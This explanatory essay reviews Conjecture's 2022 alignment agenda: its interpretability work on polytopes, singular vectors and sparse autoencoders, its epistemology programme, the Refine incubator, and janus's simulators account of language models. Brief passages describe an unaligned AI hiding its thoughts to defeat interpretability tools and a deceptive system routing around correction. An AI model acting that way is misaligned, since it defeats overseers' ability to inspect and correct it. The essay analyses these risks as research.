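# Conjecture's 2022 research agenda: interpretability, simulators and alignment epistemology

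## What did Conjecture set out to research in 2022, and why did it spread its bets?

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including very capable ones, to do what people intend. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a group they had started with Leo Gao in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open-source replica of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. EleutherAI's models included GPT-J, released in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, released in early 2022 and for a while the largest open-source language model. Most of Conjecture's early staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent researchers.

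Accounts of the company's start differ. The founding date in Conjecture's *Our Story* is March 2022, and according to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) it then had three founders and five employees. Some outside accounts give late 2021, which probably refers to the preparations. Leahy told readers of adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a question thread on the forum LessWrong, that the company had been "in the making" for close to a year. (adamShimi is the username of Adam Shimi, who led Conjecture's work on the methods of alignment research and will come up often.)

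The founders set up Conjecture as a for-profit company that would sell products. In its launch post of 8 April 2022, Conjecture (2022) explained that this would let it raise money quickly and stay free to expand its alignment research, since a company that appeals to many investors can choose those who support its mission. Its backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, Arthur Breitman, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the crypto exchange FTX. The founders kept complete control. In adamShimi's thread, the safety researcher Ethan Perez asked why the company needed products when charitable donors had plenty of money for this work, and whether profitable products would speed up the race between AI developers. Leahy answered that grants had come with more hurdles and conditions than venture capital, and that grantmakers had generally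 been unwilling to give the eight-figure sum the founders wanted. He said largely separate teams would build the products using existing capabilities. He added that the strategy would change if donors offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

### The agenda of April 2022

Conjecture set out its research agenda in a short section of its launch post. The agenda was about prosaic alignment, which is alignment research that assumes the first very capable AI will come from today's machine-learning methods. Conjecture named three initial directions and gave a reason for each.

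Conjecture wanted a new way of thinking about large language models. It proposed treating GPT-like models as simulators, which play out many text-producing characters and processes (the simulacra), instead of as agents with their own goals. It expected this to raise different questions about alignment. It also hoped for a high-level model of how language models would scale and influence the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

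Conjecture chose mechanistic interpretability for its experimental research, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes from its weights and internal activations. Much of the existing work, by Chris Olah and others, traced "circuits", small groups of connected neurons whose joint function a person can work out by inspection. Conjecture wanted insights that would also apply to models with many billions of parameters. Its examples were finding and editing the place where a model stores a fact, training a language model to label the neurons of another network, and studying the general algorithms a model uses to learn a task from examples in its prompt. It hoped to supply tools that alignment proposals would need and to restate conceptual problems in concrete terms.

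The last direction, history and philosophy of alignment, involved no experiments. Conjecture planned to map the existing approaches, translate between them, revisit ideas that people had abandoned too quickly and propose new ones, so that the field could become more varied while staying productive. Shimi would also manage a structure for hosting independent researchers, with an incubator for newcomers who wanted to develop their own research directions.

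Conjecture expected AGI soon, and Shimi's working estimate that spring was 5 to 15 years. It generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that models keep gaining abilities, perhaps up to general intelligence, as developers train larger versions on more data with more computing power. It also thought the first AGI would probably come from modern architectures and learning methods. These beliefs gave Conjecture good reason to study the language models of the day and to work quickly.

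Conjecture called itself closest in spirit to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that also worked on prosaic alignment. It also saw an overlap with Anthropic on the scaling hypothesis and interpretability, but put more emphasis on conceptual work. Leahy described Conjecture's agenda as higher-variance than Redwood's because it added conceptual research and research about research. Conjecture also planned to train its own large models, partly to study how alignment techniques behave at different model sizes, and partly because some properties might appear only in models near the state of the art. When Perez asked why the founders had not joined an existing group, Leahy said they could not walk into one, announce a new way of thinking about GPT and ask for a team to work on it.

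### Why a mix

Shimi (2022) made the fullest argument for variety a day after the launch, in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress, because research on hard problems mostly advances through ideas that are wrong in useful ways. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's, and chemists reached ionic theory by combining several approaches that each captured part of the picture. Shimi concluded from such cases that ten good researchers with different angles are worth more than ten copies of the best one, because any single angle yields less and less evidence over time. He gave the example of Einstein, who by his account was a weaker mathematician than Poincaré but had a knack for seeing what the known laws of physics already implied.

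I would put more weight on the diminishing returns than on the history.

The historical cases are all successes, picked in hindsight, and Shimi granted that most odd ideas turn out to be garbage. The historical cases also took far longer than 5 to 15 years. Shimi replied that researchers should find ways to speed science up by studying what had slowed it down before. This is why Conjecture, a startup of eight people, had a programme in the history and philosophy of science.

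Alignment research also had little variety. Newcomers mostly learned the field from a few established researchers, and Shimi argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that they also adopted their mentors' picture of the problem. Leahy made the same case on business grounds, arguing that a company would add nothing if it worked only on the projects everyone already favoured. He wanted to be able, within five years, to spend a billion dollars on many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing its own research bet.

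Conjecture pursued different kinds of research within one organization so that they could correct each other. Interpretability would show whether a concept such as deception matched anything inside a real network, and the conceptual researchers would tell the experimenters what was worth looking for. But the bets were less diversified than they looked, because the simulators work and the interpretability work both depended on language models being the way to reach AGI. Shimi's epistemology team and the incubator provided most of the hedge against that belief being wrong.

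### Alignment epistemology

Conjecture used "epistemology" for the study of how alignment research produces knowledge and how it could do so better. Shimi, in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, had compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, where there are no patients to examine and no way to try a drug. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, expanded the comparison into six assumptions that scientists and engineers commonly make without noticing. He thought all six doubtful for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world:

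1. *Boundedness*: the problem has limits that one can estimate. A bridge designer knows roughly what load to expect. Nobody knows a limit, short of the laws of physics, on what a future AI could work out and do.
2. *Direct access*: one can experiment on the thing itself. In 2022 no such AI existed.
3. *Iteration*: one can fail safely and try again.
4. *Relaxed ergodicity*: averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. A powerful optimizer brings about states of the world that were very improbable before.
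5. *Closedness*: one can study the thing in isolation. Computer security has a standing counterexample in attacks that exploit a processor's power consumption, which formal models usually leave out.
6. *Newtonian reaction*: the system responds to a push in a straightforward way. Cancers often do not; block some of their signalling pathways and they may adapt through the others.

Iteration is the best example of a standard engineering method that may fail for alignment. Reading about the Apollo programme, Shimi was surprised by how much of it broke. Secondary engines blew up, seams evaporated, and metal sheets warped under simulated temperatures of outer space. The engineers got people to the Moon and back by testing everything under as many conditions as they could and changing it until it stopped breaking. If an AI acts on a large scale before anyone can interrupt it, the first serious failure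 may leave nobody able to learn from it. Engineers therefore need either a solution before they switch the system on or a guarantee that they can iterate safely, which Shimi thought was almost the same thing as a solution. Without safe iteration, they also can't make up for the lack of direct access by waiting until the AI exists and studying it then.

This argument is in some tension with the rest of the agenda. If the first AGI comes from current methods, as Conjecture believed, then current models are early versions of it, and experiments on them give researchers partial access to it and many safe tries. The remaining dispute is over the gap between harmless models and dangerous ones, and whether behaviour changes across it in ways that earlier tests don't detect. Shimi had reasons to expect that it does. One was deception, since a deceptive system may respond to correction by finding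 another route to the same end. He did not estimate how large the gap is. He asked readers only to debate the six assumptions instead of making them silently, while Conjecture's own position, given in an appendix, was that each would break by default.

By September the epistemology team (Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux) had a proposal for what to do about it. Shimi (2022), in *Methodological Therapy*, described interviews with a handful of alignment researchers, including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, about what took them the most effort. They named running experiments most often, then formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems. The team asked whether researchers needed to do these things at all, rather than how to do them faster, and found a historical case of someone managing without each. Faraday, for instance, worked out key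 principles of electromagnetism from careful experiments and drawings of lines of force, without formalizing them. The team suspected that researchers follow "cached methodologies", rules about how to do research that they no longer notice they are following. Therapy meant stating such a rule explicitly and comparing it with alternatives from the history of science.

One example of a cached methodology is the rule that one has to prove a statement to learn whether it is true. Complexity theorists have no proof that P≠NP, the claim that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly, yet they have gathered evidence for it by connecting it to many other problems, notably to the points at which approximation algorithms stop working. An alignment researcher stuck on a theorem would therefore first ask what the theorem is for. If the aim is to learn whether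 some claim about AI systems is likely to be true, a web of connected results may be enough and may take less work. If the aim is a guarantee for a system that allows no second try, a proof is still needed. Shimi's team allowed for such cases, and its list of questions included what purpose a cached methodology serves and what harm removing it might cause.

The historical cases show that each activity can be unnecessary in some settings, but not whether the people in the interviews had easier substitutes. Shimi could not yet point to an alignment result that the therapy had produced, and he planned a trial with Conjecture's interpretability team and the incubator's participants. Two months later, Conjecture concluded that its epistemological work had so far "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

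### Refine

The incubator, Refine, came closest to testing the case for variety. Besides the influence of mentors, Shimi saw two obstacles for people who might bring new approaches. Many believed they first had to master the whole alignment literature, advanced mathematics, or machine learning, and those who started alone got almost no feedback. Refine would pay a few of them for three months, with Shimi as a generalist mentor who had no research direction of his own for them to join.

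He selected first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", in the investor Paul Graham's phrase, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for understanding of alignment. The programme began with two weeks on the philosophy of science and the epistemology of alignment, followed by ten weeks of generating ideas. A participant brought an idea to the group, which discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and limits. The participant then pursued any new questions it raised, or wrote it up and started on another if it led nowhere for the time being.

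The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the first cohort, which ran from August to October 2022 in France and then London. Its members were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They published around 25 posts. Those on the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page include Bricman's "Representational Tethers", on tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, and Chin's "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time".

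Shimi published his postmortem, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), on 24 November. Refine had aimed to produce new researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and he scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these did not differ radically from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. Conjecture called Refine "a better fieldbuilding effort than research effort" and planned no second cohort.

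Shimi first blamed the programme's execution. He had advertised on the websites, Slacks and Discords of effective altruists and rationalists, communities that already supplied most alignment researchers, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He had not selected hard enough for people who could generate their own ideas and cope with the difficulties of independent work. And the programme should have begun with exercises, criticism of existing models of alignment and an overview of the state of the art. He also doubted the goal itself. He now thought that training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, which is a poor choice on short timelines for someone who has a plan of his own. Other programmes, especially SERI MATS, were already training researchers well.

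This is weak evidence against pluralism. Suppose such a programme gave each participant a one in five chance of arriving at a radically new agenda, which would be remarkably high. A cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The cohort also had little of the variety that pluralism calls for, since it came from the usual places and, by Shimi's account, spent much of its time on two of his own concepts. Refine also tested only whether three months can produce varied agendas, not whether such agendas help to solve alignment.

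The result does bear on that narrower question. In the postmortem, Shimi proposed teaching participants more about alignment, and earlier, the next time. But he had originally argued that learning the field from insiders makes newcomers think like them. If people need a deep model of the problem before their ideas become relevant, and absorbing that model narrows their ideas, then variety is harder to achieve than the plan for Refine allowed. Conjecture still believed in larger portfolios of bets, but no longer thought it had the money for one.

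### The infohazard policy

Conjecture meant to publish regularly on the Alignment Forum, but it kept its research private by default and reviewed everything internally before release. It worried about infohazards, meaning information that could bring AGI closer by making AI systems more capable. For example, someone who studies a network in order to align it may accidentally discover a way to train it faster.

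Conjecture published the rules in July as its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Every project is secret (open only to people on a written list), private (open to particular groups) or public. A new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Leahy, as coordinator, has access to all secret and private projects and settles doubtful cases. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree; Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth as the outsiders. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders, loses their job. Conjecture restricted access even among its own staff because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

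Such barriers to sharing information are hard to reconcile with a plan in which different kinds of researcher correct each other, and Conjecture acknowledged that most ideas are valuable only when shared. The policy also had a drawback for outsiders. In adamShimi's thread, Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools developed now would extend to more general decision-making systems. Leahy said yes, but that the explanation might be infohazardous and would first have to go through internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had concluded, and nobody in the thread replied.

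## What did the interpretability team try, and what did it find?

Explaining a neural network requires deciding what its parts are. The obvious candidates are the neurons, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

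Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation, which they called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They argued that a network can represent more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space, whose coordinates are the neurons' activations, and letting the directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is present, at strength 1, a reading along A's direction gives 1, and readings along B and C give −0.5. Many networks pass such numbers through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the two false readings. When A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at a time.

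In its first large project, the team tried to work out what the basic unit of an explanation should be, which was not one of the example approaches in Conjecture's April agenda. It took up two of those approaches, editing and automatic labelling, in a smaller project in November. The entry in Conjecture's *Latest Articles* that comes closest to studying the algorithms models use to learn from a prompt is "Searching for Search", a loose collection of thoughts on how to look for search processes inside transformers, the networks behind modern language models. In July, Lee Sharkey argued in "Circumventing interpretability" that an unaligned AI would have reason to make its thoughts hard to read, so a capable system might defeat interpretability tools.

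### The polytope lens

A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and passes the result on only if it is positive. A flat boundary therefore splits the space of inputs into a side where the neuron is on and a side where it is off. Many neurons cut the space into regions called polytopes. Within a polytope the same neurons are on, so the whole network acts as one affine function, multiplying the input by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. Black and colleagues labelled each polytope with a "spline code", a row of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on.

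Take a network with three neurons that computes f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(x + y − 1). It has seven polytopes:

| Code (neurons for x, y, x + y − 1) | f(x, y) in that region |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 100 | x |
| 010 | y |
| 110 | x + y |
| 101 | 2x + y − 1 |
| 011 | x + 2y − 1 |
| 111 | 2x + 2y − 1 |

The code 001 never occurs, because x + y cannot exceed 1 when neither x nor y is positive. The point (0.2, 0.3) is in region 110, where f gives 0.5. The point (0.8, 1.2) is in the same direction from the origin but four times as far out, which puts it in region 111. f gives 3.0 there, which is six times as much. How the network treats a point therefore depends on its distance from the origin as well as its direction.

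Similarly, when Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network classified it as a cheetah. An account of features as directions therefore needs a range of sizes within which each direction keeps its meaning, but it does not specify one. The team thought polytopes might provide this range. Neighbouring polytopes have codes that differ in one digit and usually apply similar functions, so a group of nearby polytopes could serve as the unit of meaning.

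The team tested this idea in three ways. First, it grouped nearby activations with a clustering algorithm to check whether small regions of activation space have a single meaning. Most of the clusters did, such as those for particular kinds of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA letters in GPT2-small. Clustering the spline codes instead also produced groups with a single meaning. But the team also used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT2-small, and most of those had a single meaning too, so directions did better than a strong version of the polytope idea would suggest. One reader also pointed out in the comments that it is unsurprising for a network to put similar inputs close together. A more telling test would check whether the different meanings of one polysemantic direction separate along it.

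The team next tested whether polytope boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For pairs of images, it counted the digits in which their codes differed and divided by the distance between their activations. The trained InceptionV1 showed the expected pattern, and the gap grew in later layers. An untrained copy of the network did not show this pattern. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but Black and colleagues called it small.

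The last prediction, that a network's classification should change where a scaled activation crosses many boundaries, held only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and the origin, so they seemed to mark how far one can shrink an activation before its meaning changes. But when the team scaled activations up, the classification often changed in places with few boundaries.

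The polytope description also fit GPT-2 imperfectly. The model uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which blurs the edges of its polytopes, and the team had not worked out how to treat attention, the mechanism transformers use to move information between words.

### Nanda's objection and Conjecture's verdict

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had given feedback on the paper, commented that transformers posed a problem for the polytope account. They rescale their activations to a roughly fixed size before each block processes them. If a feature's meaning depended on its polytope, this rescaling could push the feature into the wrong one, so training should favour meaningful directions. Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable, but that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. Polytopes were meant to explain what a perfectly linear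 account leaves out.

Nanda answered that the directions view had never required the network to be linear. Researchers who hold it look for meaningful directions before and after each nonlinear step, and try to explain the step between them. He added that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. The existence of polytopes therefore cannot show that they are the right unit for understanding what a network has learned.

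The paper's best answer to this is its comparison with the untrained network, which showed a pattern that only training produces. But a small difference in density explains little about how a network works. Another reader asked how polytopes would help someone isolate what photos of sunny days have in common and add it to a photo of a duck. Sharkey suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, but he expected these directions to interfere with each other and did not yet know how to solve that. Without a way to break a region into reusable features, the polytope lens does little more than list regions of the network.

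On 23 November 2022, two months after publication, Conjecture similarly judged the current practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible", because the work did not let researchers do anything new. On 1 December, another Conjecture post, "Re-Examining LayerNorm", described both directions and polytopes as unhelpful or even harmful for understanding the rescaling step that Nanda had asked about.

### Reading the weights as words

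In its November retrospective, Conjecture also wrote that its research had revealed no new methods for making networks more interpretable, though it mentioned interesting results that the team was still writing up. This assessment covered published work and came before the team's two most useful results. According to Conjecture's list of articles, the team published its work on singular vectors on 28 November and its work on sparse autoencoders on 13 December.

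Beren Millidge and Sid Black did the work on singular vectors. In a transformer, each block reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to that vector. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can apply the same conversion to any direction in the residual stream to see which tokens score highest.

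Millidge and Black took their directions from the model's weights. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix M into a sum of simple terms:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input points along the vector v, multiplies that by the number s, and outputs the result along the vector u. The terms with the largest s have the largest effect. For each matrix, Millidge and Black converted whichever vectors lay in the residual stream into lists of tokens. One attention head in GPT2-medium produced separate lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The lists from random matrices had no such themes.

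Labelling the directions of one set of matrices in GPT2-medium by hand took about six hours. Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 propose a theme for each direction's list and used a second prompt to check its answers, a method close to the automatic labelling in the April agenda. GPT-3 found a theme in about 70–80% of the directions across three sizes of GPT-2. This figure is rough because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. Lower-ranked directions were harder to interpret when labelled by hand, but GPT-3 found no decline in interpretability over the first 30.

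The method also let the team edit a model. Subtracting one term from a matrix removes the corresponding direction and leaves the others unchanged. Removing a direction related to fire lowered the probability that the model would complete a suitable prompt with "fire" much more than removing other directions did. But a single edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because other parts of the network carried the same information. The method was more practical than anything in the polytope paper because it needed no data and allowed a direct test of cause and effect.

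Singular value decomposition could not solve superposition, because a matrix has no more singular directions than dimensions, while a network in superposition has more features than dimensions. One reader suggested sparse coding, a technique from the 1990s that describes each data point as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Two weeks later, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge published an attempt to do this.

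### Sparse autoencoders

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* used a small network with one hidden layer. It takes a vector of activations x and computes a list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Wx + b), most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds x as Dc, where each column of D is a direction in the learned dictionary. Training minimizes this loss:

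L = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σⱼ |cⱼ|

Here h is the number of dimensions in x and J is the number of dictionary items. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The number α sets the balance between the two. Each column of D has length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns.

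A low loss does not show that the dictionary contains the features the network really uses. The team therefore began with artificial data whose features it knew. It drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and built each data point from about five of them. To measure recovery, it found the closest dictionary item to each true feature and averaged the similarities:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g maxⱼ cos(Dⱼ, F_g)

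G is the number of true features F, and a score of 1 means the dictionary contains all of them. With α between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely. This held even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary, although larger dictionaries needed a larger α. The team had not expected such a simple method to work. Charlie Steiner and other readers noted that two features per dimension was a very favourable case, with much less interference than a real network probably has.

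The team then tried its method on a six-layer, 31-million-parameter language model it had trained. Nobody knew this model's true features, so the team looked for indirect signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since dictionaries that had found the true features would match, while wrong ones could differ in many ways. The similarity score between them never rose above about 0.4. Another sign was unused dictionary items, which appear when a dictionary is too large, but even a dictionary of more than 100,000 items had none. The team took this as very weak evidence that the model had over 100,000 features, about 400 for each dimension of its residual stream. If so, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

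Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected the autoencoders had needed more training. He also called it a mistake to divide the penalty by J, which weakened the penalty as the dictionary grew and made good settings harder to find. But *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy result in June 2023 and released code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai replicated it separately.

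### Descendants and parallel work

Sharkey supervised the direct successor to the interim report. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and found features that were easier to interpret than those from older methods. The interim report had lacked such a result for language models.

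Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues, made the technique far better known, but Anthropic had largely developed it in parallel. When the interim report appeared, an Anthropic researcher commented that the company had recently been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues later described the interim reports as independent work, and both groups were responding to Anthropic's paper on superposition. Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's report had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months, which seems about right given that a larger group was already working on the method.

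Sharkey also listed problems that sparse autoencoders left unsolved. The autoencoders find separable directions in the data, which may not be the directions the network uses, and they do not show how features interact. The sparsity penalty also makes them underestimate how strongly a feature is present. For example, if an autoencoder with one feature has to reconstruct the number 2 and its loss is (x − 2)² + x, the loss is lowest when x is 1.5.

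Later tests gave more reasons to doubt sparse autoencoders. In March 2024 a researcher reported that they found only 9 of 180 features describing the board in OthelloGPT, a model trained on moves from the game Othello. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared trained transformers with random ones and found broadly similar scores on the usual measures of autoencoder quality, across model sizes and layers. Nanda had raised the same objection to polytopes, but it is more serious here. If a model that has learned nothing scores about as well as a trained one, a good score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found what the trained model learned. The features may still be real, but researchers need other evidence for them, such as the effect of changing one. In March 2025 Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on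 Downstream Tasks* that simpler linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

By then Sharkey was at Apollo Research, where he led *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the field's unsolved problems. He and Braun had also turned from studying activations to studying weights. With Lucius Bushnaq and others, they proposed parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original network. It aims to keep each component as simple as possible and to need only a few for any one input. Because each component is a piece of the computation itself, the method is a direct response to Sharkey's complaint that autoencoders do not show how features interact. The first tests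 used small networks whose workings the researchers already knew.

Later papers have used ideas close to the team's, though without a clear link to its work. *Beyond Components* (2025) and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) both use singular vectors to divide up the parts of a transformer, and the latter presents this as a way to avoid the computation and approximation errors of autoencoders. The interim report ended by suggesting that developers might do better to build models without superposition. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) takes a related approach. It studies models in which most weights are zero to see whether individual weights have a meaning that holds across all the training data.

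## What does the simulators account of language models claim, and does it hold?

Conjecture's interpretability team looked for the parts of a network, while janus, a pseudonym shared by two Conjecture researchers, asked what kind of thing the whole network is. Alignment theory had mostly considered systems that pursue a goal, and janus thought this description fitted GPT-3 badly. In Conjecture's *Simulators*, published on 2 September 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, janus proposed a different one. The post is about what people now call base models, which developers have trained only to predict the next token of existing text.

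### The categories janus rejected

An agent acts to achieve a goal, as AlphaGo does when it plays Go to win. This category fits GPT poorly because GPT can produce both a scheming villain and the hero in the same scene, and both disappear when the scene ends. janus argued against calling GPT an agent whose only goal is to predict text well, because such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. GPT's training gives it no incentive to do any of this, as explained below.

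An oracle is a system optimized to give true answers. GPT's training has a different target. It minimizes the average value, over the training text, of this loss:

L = E[−log p(next token | context)]

Suppose a true answer follows some context 70% of the time in the training data and a false one 30%. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that predicts 0.99 for the true answer and 0.01 for the false one has a loss of about 1.39. Training therefore rewards the model for repeating the error as often as people make it, or, in janus's terms, for realism over truth.

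janus treated genies, which carry out commands, and tools, which do one particular task, more briefly. GPT can behave like either with the right prompt, but following instructions is only one of the many patterns in its training text.

The last category was behaviour cloning, or training a model to copy recorded behaviour. janus accepted that GPT does this, but thought the term suggested copying one person, whose abilities limit the model's. Most prompts never occurred in the training data, and GPT continues them by recombining what it has learned. To show that a predictor can outdo its demonstrators, janus cited the Decision Transformer, a model said to match the best methods for learning from recorded behaviour even when the record was random. A reader who had run such experiments pointed out that the original paper had only a toy example with random data, and that on a set of simulated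 movement tasks, random data gave 4% of the performance that expert data gave. Predictors may still be able to outdo their demonstrators, but this example does not support the claim.

### The simulator and its simulacra

A prediction becomes a simulation through a simple loop:

1. Give the model a context and get a probability for every possible next token.
2. Draw one token at random according to those probabilities.
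3. Add it to the context and start again.

Each pass through the model moves the text forward one step, much as a law of physics moves a physical system forward in time. janus called the model that supplies the rule for these steps a simulator, and the characters and processes that unfold under that rule simulacra. The rule stays the same as simulacra appear and disappear. Simulacra can have goals, and different simulacra can have conflicting ones.

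janus used the comparison with physics to argue that one poor answer is not a measure of GPT's ability. A student's failed exam doesn't reflect on the laws of physics, although those laws governed the movement of the student's pen. A different prompt may produce a more capable simulacrum. janus cited a 400% increase in GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists when the prompt looked like Python code.

The comparison is also limited because, as janus noted, a page of text leaves most of the situation behind it unspecified. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, gave the example of a news story that begins with John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. One OpenAI model put the probability that the story came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* at about 90%, but the text gave little indication of the writer or the year. The model's prediction therefore mixes many possible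 authors rather than simulating a single person. Greenblatt preferred the term "predictor" to "simulator".

He also showed that good prediction does not guarantee good simulation. Imagine a language model that gives a 1% chance at every step to a token that never occurs in real text, and that may write anything once the token has appeared. On real text, this raises the model's loss by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain that token with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. Training tests the model on contexts that people wrote, whereas generation runs on the model's own output, so small errors can lead to contexts that training never tested. janus's claim that better predictors produce text ever harder to tell from real text is therefore safe only in the limit of perfect prediction.

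### The prediction orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus derived a version for predictors, in which a model whose objective is prediction "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives ...". The model's own power limits how capable these agents can be, but there is no lower limit, since a better predictor can also predict foolish people more accurately.

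The thesis is reassuring in that lower loss does not by itself make the model, or the characters it plays, better at pursuing goals. It is also worrying, because a model with no goals of its own can still play a character with harmful ones, and that character's words can cause real harm if someone connects them to real tools.

The thesis's upper bound also allows a predictor to exceed the ability of the people who wrote its training text, because text can be harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists 8,051 followed by its factors, 83 and 97. The writer only had to multiply two primes, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict them. With larger primes, factoring is much harder than multiplying.

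### Does a predictor gain anything by steering the world?

Many arguments about AI risk depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal benefit from survival, resources and influence. janus argued that pure prediction gives a model no incentive to seek these things, because GPT does not generate text during training. If a model raised its probability for a dull word to make the rest of the sentence easier to predict, the training data would still supply the original text, so the model would have a higher loss on the current word without reducing its loss on later ones.

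janus contrasted this with a GAN, a system in which one network generates samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. One GAN for anime pictures always drew characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and because the system judged the generator only on its own pictures, avoiding them paid off. GPT cannot avoid a difficult passage in its training data.

This argument about what the loss rewards is sound, with a small qualification that janus gave in a footnote. Training also shapes the computations at early positions to help with later predictions in the same text. This lets a model prepare for later text but not change it.

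The argument is weaker where it moves from the training loss to the trained model. janus called GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that the network has learned to do what its objective rewards and has not picked up some other aim. Whether training produces such networks was one of the main open problems in alignment, and janus listed it among the questions for later posts. The argument removes one reason to expect a predictor to seek power, but it does not rule out a network that predicts well in training and does something else in unfamiliar situations.

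Jan Kulveit challenged a different assumption in 2023. People publish what models write, and developers train later models on that text. Kulveit imagined a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model then gets a lower loss if it contains the computation that produced the explanation. Over several generations, training can favour computations that make the world's text more like their predictions. Kulveit stressed that this needs no agent or intention, and expected the effect to grow as models gained live access to the internet or learned continuously.

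The loop is real, but it does not undermine janus's argument within a single training run, where the data are fixed. The selection is also slow and depends on many people's choices about what to publish and what to train on. Still, the loop means that the claim "the model cannot affect what it will have to predict" depends on how developers train models, which they can change.

### Mode collapse and a correction

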